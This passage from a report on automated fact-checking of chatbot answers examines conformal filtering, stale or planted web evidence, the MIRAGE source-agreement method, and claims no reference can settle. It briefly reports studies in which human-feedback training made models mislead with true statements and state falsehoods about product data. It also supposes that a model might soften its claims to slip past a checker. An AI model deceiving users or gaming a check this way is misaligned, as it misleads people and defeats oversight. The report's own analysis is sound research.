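This holds however bad the scores are. Poor scores just force the system to delete more.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions of each of three kinds. About a quarter of its short biographies were free of errors, and deleting around half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully acceptable answers by about 15 percentage points. The labels counted subjective statements as acceptable, so the claim that the director is the agency's most effective so far would have passed.

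With α set to 0.2, the guarantee still allows one answer in five to contain a false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto also stress that it is an average over all questions, so a chatbot could be right far more than 80% of the time about celebrities and far less about minor officials. It is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers, so a developer who labels one small set and keeps using it may get a smaller share of acceptable answers than the average. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, that share typically varied by about nine percentage points from one set to another. The guarantee may fail altogether if users start asking different kinds of questions.

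The method also counts an empty answer as correct. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 are empty and 20 contain a false claim. The method meets its 80% target, but 20 of the 70 answers with any content contain a false claim, a released risk of 29%.

Deleting claims one at a time causes a further problem in mathematics, where a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims be coherent as well as true.

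Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method when its assumptions fail. They gave the models source texts sufficient to answer each question, which is easier than real retrieval, and had gpt-5-nano label the claims after comparing its labels with people's. They set the threshold using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially for maths and when the target was high. A developer who updates the chatbot's model would therefore need to label new answers and set the threshold again.

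Small entailment models scored claims as well as language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Larger language models weren't reliably better than small ones. Asking a language model for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes or no, the format NVIDIA's self-check uses.

In the harshest test, Chen, Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply below the target, because the scores often couldn't separate the planted claims from the true ones. When they also planted at least as large a share of false claims in the labelled set as in the new answers, the method met its target again, but the threshold was stricter and many more answers came back empty.

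## When the reference material is missing, out of date or false

Even a verifier that never misjudged whether a document supported a claim could give wrong verdicts if the documents it received were out of date or false. It could reject a true claim about who runs an agency because the agency's website still listed the previous director, or approve an invented quotation because a fake news site had printed it.

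### Before and after the evidence appears

A search can miss the page that states a fact. FActScore, for example, looked for a film's director on an actor's Wikipedia page instead of the film's. At other times, no such page exists because nobody has written the fact down yet.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a test that helps to separate these problems. From February 2026, shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, then asked again once the article was online. The results, released in August, list 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before the fact checks were published and six from after. A single entry can cover several chatbots that made the same mistake. Full Fact doesn't give the number of claims it tested, so an error rate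 can't be calculated.

One claim concerned an AI-generated picture of a window on a Ryanair plane. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated it as real at first, then gave correct answers after the fact check appeared. A check against published articles might have found nothing to contradict their initial answers on the first day.

Publishing a fact check didn't always correct the chatbots' answers. Several chatbots had accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission. Grok and one Gemini model later used the fact check to give the right answer, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. It's unclear from the test whether their searches missed the article or the models found it but didn't use it. Five of the six later errors were repeats like this one. In the sixth, a new error, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran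 Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the corrections were presumably online, so the retest is weak evidence of how Gemini handles a false story in its first hours. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and to prompts that linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files. X didn't comment on Grok's errors.

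Sometimes no evidence exists because there is nothing to record. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) describes an answer from the search chatbot Perplexity stating that Czech law prohibits surrogacy. The law neither prohibits nor permits surrogacy, so a verifier could search Czech law thoroughly without finding a sentence that contradicts the answer.

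### Facts that go out of date

In the same BBC study, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot (not GitHub Copilot) answered a question about whether to worry about bird flu. It claimed that a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. The trial was real, so a verifier that ignored the article's date would approve the claim.

Voting rules are especially likely to go out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between US states, counties and precincts, and change with every election. A page with accurate information about the last election may therefore cause someone to miss voting in the next one.

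In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions about the US midterm elections, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. According to Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day.

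Error rates varied more between products than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Election offices publish their deadlines, so these differences suggest that many of the errors came from how the products found and used evidence, not from a lack of it.

McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), covered the problem, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's developer and web responses and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.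 OpenAI said "the experiment described" did not represent how voters use ChatGPT, but it seems to have meant a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found similar problems, rating 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% as potentially misleading enough to affect someone's ability to vote. The model Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, instead of November 3. Election Day in 2025 was November 4, so the model may have attached the new year to the old date.

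A developer could reduce such errors by checking answers about voting only against the election offices' current pages. Somebody would have to keep the collection of pages up to date. Refreshing it every few months, as GitHub does with its code index, would be too slow for a registration deadline. The collection would also have to record where each rule applies. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and found that several presented one UK nation's rules as if they applied across the UK.

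### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Even a well-maintained reference can contain contradictions. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, took 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia and used a program to search the rest of it for evidence against each one. The program flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The real share is probably higher, since the program may have missed some contradictions.

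The French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table wrongly dates the title to the year of his birth. Even a perfect verifier would approve the wrong date if it received only the table. Many fact-checking programs, including BAFE, would stop checking after finding the table, because they treat one supporting passage as enough.

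The problem also affects the tests researchers use to measure verifiers. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labelled using Wikipedia, Semnani and colleagues found that other text in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims marked as supported. For these claims, the verdict depends on which article the search returns.

In a larger collection of contradictions, 54.7% involved numbers, and 42% of those differed by exactly one, often in a date. Such a difference could determine whether a verifier accepts 2019 as the year of the director's appointment. Finding contradictions automatically is still hard, and the best fully automatic program had a ROC AUC of only 0.751.

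### False pages written to be found

Most of Wikipedia's contradictions are probably honest mistakes, but people also publish falsehoods deliberately. In one of Full Fact's tests, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. If those articles made the claim, it would have passed a groundedness check.

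NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false stories in circulation. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found ten leading chatbots prone to repeating falsehoods, including Russian disinformation. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard blames web search for giving chatbots access to falsehoods that people have planted for them to repeat. NewsGuard also flagged 966 AI-generated news sites in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that false articles cost far less to write than to check.

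Political campaigns also write for chatbots, though what they publish may be true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that strategists are putting more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. A check that searches the web may then find plenty of support for one candidate's account of a dispute and little for the other's.

### MIRAGE

One defence is to compare the sources with each other before relying on any of them. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, propose a system that does this before the language model writes. An output check could do the same with its evidence. MIRAGE works as follows:

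1. A search retrieves 20 passages, and the program treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs sentences from different passages that share enough words. An entailment model then estimates whether one sentence in the pair supports or contradicts the other.
3. For up to eight leading claims, it searches for counter-evidence by adding words such as "myth", "dispute" and "correction" to the claim.
4. It scores each claim and removes the ones that fit badly with the rest.
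5. If the remaining claims come from at least two websites and don't contradict each other too much, the language model writes its answer from them. Otherwise, the model ignores the search results and answers from memory.

The score in the fourth step is

score = ln(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × relevance

where n is the number of other claims that support this one. Trust is a fixed rating of the website, with 0.9 for Wikipedia, 0.8 for government and university sites, 0.5 for ordinary commercial sites and 0.2 for forums. Relevance measures how well the passage matched the question. The first supporting claim adds 0.69 to the score, while the gap between the most and least trusted websites is worth only 0.35, so agreement counts for more than reputation. The program then looks for the set of claims with the highest total, adding points for each supporting pair and subtracting them for each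 contradictory one.

To test MIRAGE, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini insert errors into accurate passages by changing a place or a date, reversing a fact, framing true statements misleadingly or inventing details. They measured answers with VeriScore's F1, which is higher when an answer makes many claims that a separate web search supports and few that it doesn't. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average over four sets of questions. It scored 75.9 from memory alone.

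| Retrieved passages | Ordinary retrieval | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 |

When half the passages were altered, ordinary retrieval did much worse than no retrieval, and MIRAGE recovered nearly all of the loss. The other four models showed broadly the same pattern. But MIRAGE did not use the search results for 12.8% of questions even when every passage was accurate, for 51.4% when half were altered, and for all questions when every passage was altered.

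In that last case, MIRAGE's answers came entirely from memory. They scored slightly higher than the ordinary answers from memory. Eletter and colleagues attribute this partly to a prompt that asks the model to avoid speculation and admit uncertainty. Memory is a good fallback for well-known subjects but a poor one for details such as a new registration deadline or the head of a minor agency.

It is also unclear how MIRAGE detected the altered passages. Its limit on contradictions is very loose, allowing up to 98% of the links between the remaining claims to be contradictions. Dropping that limit lowered the score by only 4.9% when every passage was altered, while dropping the rule about two websites lowered it by 26.5%. MIRAGE treats all passages without a web address as coming from one unknown site, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed to leave addresses out of the altered text. If those passages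 reached MIRAGE without addresses, the two-website rule would have rejected them regardless of their content, but it would not reject articles from actual fake news sites for this reason, because those sites have addresses.

### When agreement between sources misleads

MIRAGE assumes that accurate sources tend to agree and that false ones contradict each other. This suits the experiment, where GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately and its errors would seldom match, but not a planted story that appears in the same form on many sites. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that such coordinated falsehoods may look trustworthy.

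Agreement can also mislead when nobody is lying. Suppose a county moves its registration deadline forward. The county's own page gives the new date, but six commercial websites still give the old one. If the sentences are similar enough for MIRAGE to compare, each old date has five supporters and scores

ln 6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.04

before relevance, which can add at most 0.3. The county's date has no supporters and scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. It also contradicts the other six, so removing it raises the total. MIRAGE would then have six websites in full agreement on the wrong date. The search for counter-evidence might prevent this, but only if it turned up a page that contradicted the old date.

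The mistake is to count each website as an independent source, when all six may have copied the date from one list. A better check would look for a common origin and use the date on the county's page, because the county sets the deadline.

### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no evidence either way, the check has to do something with the claim. Blocking it suppresses true but obscure facts, while passing it lets inventions through. An empty search is more informative for some claims than for others, because it depends on how likely the search was to find a true one. Let π be the share of such claims that are true, and m the chance that the search finds nothing for a true claim. If the false ones are inventions that no page supports, then

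P(true, given that the search found nothing) = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Suppose that 90% of the claims are true. A search of a newspaper's nearly complete archive might miss 2% of real quotations, so a quotation that it can't find has only a 15% chance of being real. A search for the year in which a small agency appointed its director might miss the correct year 80% of the time, so a year that it can't find still has an 88% chance of being right. A sensible check would therefore block the quotation and perhaps release the year with a note that it found no source.

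How to handle a claim with no source also depends on the harm it could do if false. A note that no source exists is enough for a date, but an accusation of fraud can hurt the person accused even with that note. The developer could reasonably block the accusation even if it were more likely true than false.

When chatbots decline fewer questions, they may repeat more falsehoods as well as reject more. The Decoder reports that the ten leading chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. The share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, so the share that rejected it must have risen from 51% to 65%. On balance, the chatbots replaced 31 refusals per hundred questions with 14 good answers and 17 bad ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that answering more questions and searching the web also made the chatbots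 more useful for some prompts. NewsGuard's questions are about known falsehoods, so answering more often would probably have better results on ordinary questions.

Refusals can also affect some people more than others. In IFPG's test, the products gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Gardner reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish. A check that blocked every claim without evidence in the user's language would probably widen this gap.

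### Who should choose the sources

Hardly anyone disputes that a county's election office can settle the county's registration deadline, but on contested public questions the choice of sources can determine the verdict. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum AI judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failures therefore depended on Forum AI's views about balance and good sources, which other people might not share.

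MIRAGE's trust ratings raise the same issue. Someone who thinks Wikipedia or the major newspapers have a political slant would object to ranking them above other websites, and someone who distrusts the current government would object to the high rating for its pages.

Fact-checkers are one candidate for the job because they have experience judging evidence, and the chatbots that corrected themselves in Full Fact's test often cited its articles. But US Vice-President JD Vance has called "misinformation" an ugly Soviet-era word and suggested that people who use it want to tell others what to think. Full Fact (2025) strongly disagrees, arguing that meaningful public debate depends on being able to identify and verify information. Vance's objection has more force against an output check than against a published article, because readers can reject the reasoning in a fact check but can't dispute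 an answer that a filter has removed.

Governments have an interest in what chatbots say, and officials who could decide which sources a chatbot relies on could shape what it tells people about them. The New Republic describes an executive order that bars US federal agencies from buying AI models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". President Trump defended it by saying that Americans don't want "woke" AI, and a government may reasonably care whether the software it buys is slanted. In the same month, July 2025, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

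Leaving the choice to developers avoids direct government control but gives a few companies great influence over public debate. Full Fact argues that these companies shouldn't assess their own work. Relying on the open web doesn't avoid the problem. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current AI tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

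A developer could publish its list of sources and name the source behind each blocked claim, which would at least let people challenge its choice of sources. Full Fact similarly publishes the questions and model answers behind its benchmark, so critics can dispute them one by one. But campaigns and propagandists would also learn from the list which sites to target.

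## Claims that no reference text can settle

Some claims would remain unsettled even if everyone agreed on which sources to use. For example, no archive can settle whether an agency's director is the most effective it has had. Many checkers drop such claims before searching.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993". Rajendhran and colleagues' wording of the definition excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. Similarly, in VEX-Bench, Huang and colleagues hold that pure opinion and vague rhetoric contain nothing to check.

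Extracting only verifiable claims makes sense for grading a model. Older systems extracted everything, including "3.2 is a number", and a model shouldn't lose marks because a Google search can't confirm an opinion. But in an output check, anything the extractor drops reaches the user unchecked. The seizure advice that Google got backwards was a list of instructions, so an extractor that strictly followed the definition of a verifiable claim would have skipped all of it.

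### How much of an answer goes unchecked

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) studied answers from Microsoft's Copilot in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Annotators judged that 63% of about 5,900 sentences contained a factual claim, so more than a third gave a checker nothing to look up. Many sentences that did contain a claim were only partly checkable. If a sentence says that a partnership between two companies "illustrates the power of innovation", a checker can confirm only that the partnership exists.

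VeriScore's extractor found a claim in only 68% of the sentences that contained one, so it would have checked something in about 43% of all sentences. SAFE had the opposite problem, extracting claims from nearly every sentence, including 93% of those in which people saw no factual claim.

Copilot wrote these answers from web searches, so they probably contain more facts than most chatbot output. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies averaged 2.24 verifiable claims per sentence for prompts designed to draw out facts, 0.92 for prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 for stories.

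*WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) ran VeriScore's extractor on 7,587 ChatGPT replies from real English conversations, excluding maths and programming. The extractor found at least one verifiable claim in 72% of the replies, although only a third of the users' messages asked for information. One user asked for a fake lawsuit set in Ontario, and ChatGPT based it on a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist. These findings count against HaluGate's first step, which decides from the question alone whether an answer needs checking.

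Many conversations aren't mainly about facts. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. In 44% of them, Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. In a study of ChatGPT summarised by United Nations University, about 29% of use was for practical guidance and about 24% was for seeking information.

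Even claims that fit the definition often remain unsettled. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators compared each of 320 extracted claims with up to ten search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. Some claims were too general, such as one about an unidentified systematic review. For others, the results didn't confirm that the parts of the claim were connected.

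### What a checker would need

A vague claim has to be defined before it can be checked. To check that "many" recent discoveries have changed our understanding of history, a program would need a threshold for "many" and a definition of "changed". *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls phrases like "many experts say" weasel words, because they sound authoritative without naming anybody. Some vagueness is easy to fix. If an answer says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies, it could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or one field at each. The developer can have the model rewrite the sentence to specify which, and then check it.

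No reference text can settle a value judgment such as "technological progress should be inclusive", because people can agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about it. A checker can still separate a judgment from a fact in the same sentence. Given a sentence about a star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, kept only the number. Advice also rests on facts that a program could check, such as whether two medicines are safe together. But whether the advice is good also depends on the user's aims and circumstances, which no reference text contains.

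A forecast can't be checked against an outcome that hasn't happened yet. No outcome will contradict a forecast that solar power "could" dominate the US grid within ten years. Forecasts with dates and probabilities are better, because a developer can later check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. That check measures the forecaster's record, but it comes too late for the user reading the answer now.

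Counterfactual claims describe something that didn't happen. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Pinecrest, one of the five California cities with the lowest school enrolment, would not have been among them if it had opened a new campus in 2020. A database can supply the real enrolment figures, but a checker would also need a theory of how families choose schools, and two reasonable theories could lead to opposite verdicts.

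A single study can refute a claim of absence such as "no study has found a link", but confirming the claim would take a search of every study, including unpublished ones. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if it would probably have found such a study had one existed. A complete list can settle some claims of absence. For example, a full register of an agency's directors can show that nobody with a given name ever ran it. For medical research, a checker could release a narrower claim, such as "a search of PubMed today found no trial of this drug in children."

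The fact that no source contradicts a claim is weak evidence that the claim is true. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), the share of confirmed claims fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more obscure, while the share shown to be false stayed under 2%.

### The director's reforms and the director's rank

The fourth claim in the invented answer is that the director's reforms caused the fall in complaints. Assuming the 12% fall is real, a strict grounding check should flag this claim if the study reports only that complaints fell after the reforms, and pass it if the study states that the reforms caused the fall. Neither result settles whether the reforms worked, because that depends on how many complaints there would have been without them, which nobody could count.

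A researcher would estimate this number by comparison. Suppose that complaints to similar agencies without such reforms fell 9% over the same period. The estimated effect of the reforms is then

−12 − (−9) = −3 percentage points

so most of the fall would have happened anyway. This assumes that complaints to the director's agency would otherwise have followed the same trend, and no document can confirm that. The fall might not be an improvement either. If the reforms included closing the telephone line for complaints, fewer people may have complained because it was harder to do so.

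A program could collect these figures and do the subtraction, but that would be research, and other researchers could dispute the choice of agencies. Splitting the claim into smaller ones doesn't help, because a verifier could confirm that there were reforms and that complaints fell and still have no evidence that the reforms caused the drop.

The fifth claim, that the director is the most effective the agency has had, depends on what "effective" means. Suppose that complaints fell 12% and waiting times 5% under this director, while complaints fell 4% and waiting times 30% under a predecessor. If w is the weight given to complaints and 1 − w the weight given to waiting times, the current director comes out ahead only if

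12w + 5(1 − w) > 4w + 30(1 − w)

which means that w must be greater than 25/33, or about 0.76. In other words, complaints must count for more than three times as much as waiting times. Somebody who had waited a year for a decision might well choose a different weight. The calculation also gives each director credit for the whole change, which brings back the problem with the fourth claim.

A narrower version of the claim would be easier to check. The agency's records could show whether complaints fell more under this director than under any other, although the comparison may not appear in any single document.

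### When the answer is in the data but not in any passage

Many public claims summarise large tables of data. Theologitis and colleagues mention Joe Biden's claim that US inflation was the lowest among leading economies and Donald Trump's claim that Washington had 41 homicides per 100,000 people. They point to official price and crime data as a way to check these claims. A verifier that looks for a supporting sentence may find only other people repeating the claim.

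ClaimDB tests whether models can do the calculations needed to check a claim against a database. It has 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, about 110 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once.

Theologitis and colleagues started from existing pairs of questions and database queries. They kept queries that sort records, calculate totals or averages, or combine several tables, and ran them to get the right answers. GPT-5 then wrote claims that each answer supported or contradicted. It also wrote claims that the database couldn't settle, because they were subjective, counterfactual or about something the database didn't record. Three models from other companies reviewed the claims, and a single objection removed a claim.

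Thirty models were tested on about 1,000 claims, a third of each type, and could query the database up to 20 times. GPT-5 mini was the most accurate at 82.7%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80.9% and Gemini 3 Flash at 80.1%. Guessing would score 33%, and 17 of the models scored below 55%. The open models were all small or medium-sized, and the commercial ones were the cheaper versions, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Without database access, GPT-5 mini scored only 36.7%, so its success came from the queries and not from memory.

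For an output check, the types of error matter more than the overall score. GPT-5 mini rejected about a quarter of the claims that the data supported. Its precision and recall imply that it passed about 5% of the claims that the data contradicted or couldn't settle. It also gave a firm verdict on 22% of the claims that the data couldn't settle. Some open models, such as Qwen3, made the opposite error and often answered "not enough information" when the data could settle the claim.

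A reference text may fail to settle a claim because it lacks the necessary records, as with a claim about homeschooling in a town. More records would settle that claim, but not a claim about which town has the most nurturing schools, which is a matter of judgment.

### True claims that mislead

Here is another invented answer about the director:

*The director's brother joined a building firm in 2020. The agency paid the firm $2 million that year. The agency's chief auditor left in December.*

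Suppose that all three sentences are true, but the answer omits that the agency signed the contract in 2017, two years before the director arrived, that the brother joined after the last payment, and that the auditor retired on a date announced long before. A claim-by-claim check would pass the whole answer, even though most readers would wrongly conclude that the director steered money to a relative and that the auditor left because of it.

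A text can mislead partly through the order in which it presents events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this on summaries of books and television episodes in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had a model split each summary into events, shuffle them, and write a new summary in the new order. In one original summary, a man is violent before his girlfriend leaves him and goes out with somebody else. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so she seems to have provoked him.

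They measured the shuffling by the share of pairs of events that end up in the wrong order:

shuffle = pairs out of order / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts one pair in ten out of order. That gives a score of 0.1, which falls in the hardest of the test's four levels. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, had a ROC AUC of 0.505 across the levels, about the same as guessing. The best method, having GPT-4o mini read the whole text, reached only 0.642. Zheng, Lapata and Pan's own system, which checks the order of events as well as the facts, did over 8% better than other systems that split the text. A checker can at least look for false order, because the source contains the true order.

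Omissions are harder to check. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government would provide them. A verifier that can answer only "supported" or "unsupported" has no verdict for such statements, but human fact-checkers do. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes PolitiFact's "Half True" rating as covering statements that leave out important details or take things out of context.

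To find an omission, a checker has to work out what readers will conclude and then find the fact that would change their minds. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models could often infer readers' conclusions from a claim and its context, but were much less reliable at identifying how a message misled, particularly when it did so by leaving out information. One remedy is to compare the text with other coverage of the same events. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) has a language model infer what an article left out and why, while the system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes the missing fact as a sentence and uses it to judge the article. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) applies a similar comparison to news previews that are accurate but leave out something important from the full story.

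These methods might catch the answer about the building firm if a newspaper had reported the date of the contract. If none had, the checker would have nothing to compare the answer with. Every answer also leaves out almost everything that could be said, so the checker has to decide which omissions matter.

A chatbot can argue for a position while making few false claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) analysed 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations with persuasive chatbots, and rated 95.7% of them as more likely accurate than not. In three-quarters of the conversations, every claim got that rating. A filter with the same standard would have left most of the conversations unchanged, whether or not they gave a fair picture. The ratings don't show that the conversations were misleading, since a good argument can persuade people too.

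Liang and colleagues found that training models on human feedback made "paltering", or misleading people with true statements, more frequent and more harmful. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The training also led to more outright falsehoods. When Llama 3 8B had data showing that a product in a simulated shop lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 12% of cases before the training and 68% after. A grounding check could catch those falsehoods by comparing the answers with the product data, but it would pass the praise for the fund.

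### Where people disagree too

A better verifier won't settle a claim if people can't agree on the verdict. The table below shows how well people agreed on four kinds of judgment, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What people judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether search results support a claim | 0.73 | Song and colleagues |
| Whether a sentence contains a checkable claim | 0.44 at first, 0.72 later | Metropolitansky and Larson |
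| Whether a claim is worth checking | 0.58 to 0.67 | Joko and colleagues |
| Whether a text has faults such as paltering or weasel words | 0.03 to 0.18 | Liang and colleagues |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts and statistics. The people in them were researchers and study participants. Professional fact-checkers, who share written standards, might agree more.

Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators improved after two practice rounds in which they discussed their disagreements, so much of the early disagreement was probably about how to apply the instructions. Clearer instructions could help a model too. Liang and colleagues' participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Their AI judge matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, including every case where at least 80% of the participants agreed. The main limit on this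 task therefore seems to be that people disagree about the answers, rather than the judge's ability.

### Reporting what named sources say

A supporter of output checks can reply that a checker only has to confirm that somebody called the director the most effective, not decide whether the director is. "The newspaper's 2023 editorial called the director the most effective in the agency's history" is a claim about a document, and a checker can look up the words. Similarly, an answer can report that a study's authors credit the reforms for the fall in complaints.

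Attributing a judgment to its source works well when the user wants to know who holds which view. It also prevents some serious errors, such as presenting the SEC's allegations against Grybniak as a court's findings. But it answers an easier question than the one the user asked. Somebody who asks whether the reforms worked learns only that certain authors think they did. Choosing whom to quote also still requires judgment. An answer that quotes three admirers of the director and no critics would pass a check of every attribution, but it would mislead in the same way as the answer about the building firm.

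Attributions can go wrong in smaller ways too. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence that begins "According to CNN", praises solar power and then predicts that it could soon dominate the grid. It's unclear whether the prediction is CNN's or the chatbot's. In another example, a source describes a man called Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may confirm it with a page about a Miller who designs buildings.

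### Five ways to handle an open claim

A developer has to decide what to do with claims that the checker can't settle. Here are five options for the claim about the director's effectiveness.

| Policy | What the user reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The director is the most effective that the agency has had. | The opinion looks like a checked fact. |
| Label | The same sentence, marked as a matter of judgment | Readers may ignore frequent labels. |
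| Attribute | A 2023 editorial called the director the agency's most effective. | The choice of source can mislead. |
| Soften | The director may be one of the agency's most effective. | The claim says almost nothing. |
| Refuse | Nothing, or a note that the chatbot won't rank directors | The user gets no answer. |

If a check's extractor drops opinions and advice, the check passes all of them by default. This is fine for a restaurant recommendation, but readers who know that a developer checks its chatbot's answers may assume that the check covered every sentence.

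A labelling system needs a third verdict, such as the "Undecidable" that the checker in *FactBench* (2024) returns when the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and colleagues used an extractor that explicitly collects causal claims, so these at least reach the verifier. A useful label would distinguish "we found no source for this" from "this is a matter of opinion", because the user can search further in the first case. Labels also have to be rare, and a developer who labelled every sentence without a factual claim would label more than a third of the sentences in Copilot's answers.

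Claimify drops sentences with "could" as speculation, so changing "the reforms caused the fall" to "the reforms could have contributed to the fall" may remove the claim from the check altogether. A model trained to pass such a check might learn to soften its claims this way. Replacing the claim with a measurable one, such as the size of the fall under each director, gives readers more information and the checker something to verify.

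Refusing every claim that no reference text can settle would make a chatbot useless for much of what people ask, including most advice. Refusal makes more sense for damaging claims, such as speculation about why a company's auditor left.

Every policy except passing all claims requires the checker to identify open claims, and GPT-5 mini missed more than a fifth of them in ClaimDB. A developer could reduce this risk by having the checker sort claims by type before it looks for evidence. The checker would then send the claims containing "caused" and "most effective" to be reworded or attributed, and search for evidence only on the date, the quotation and the study.
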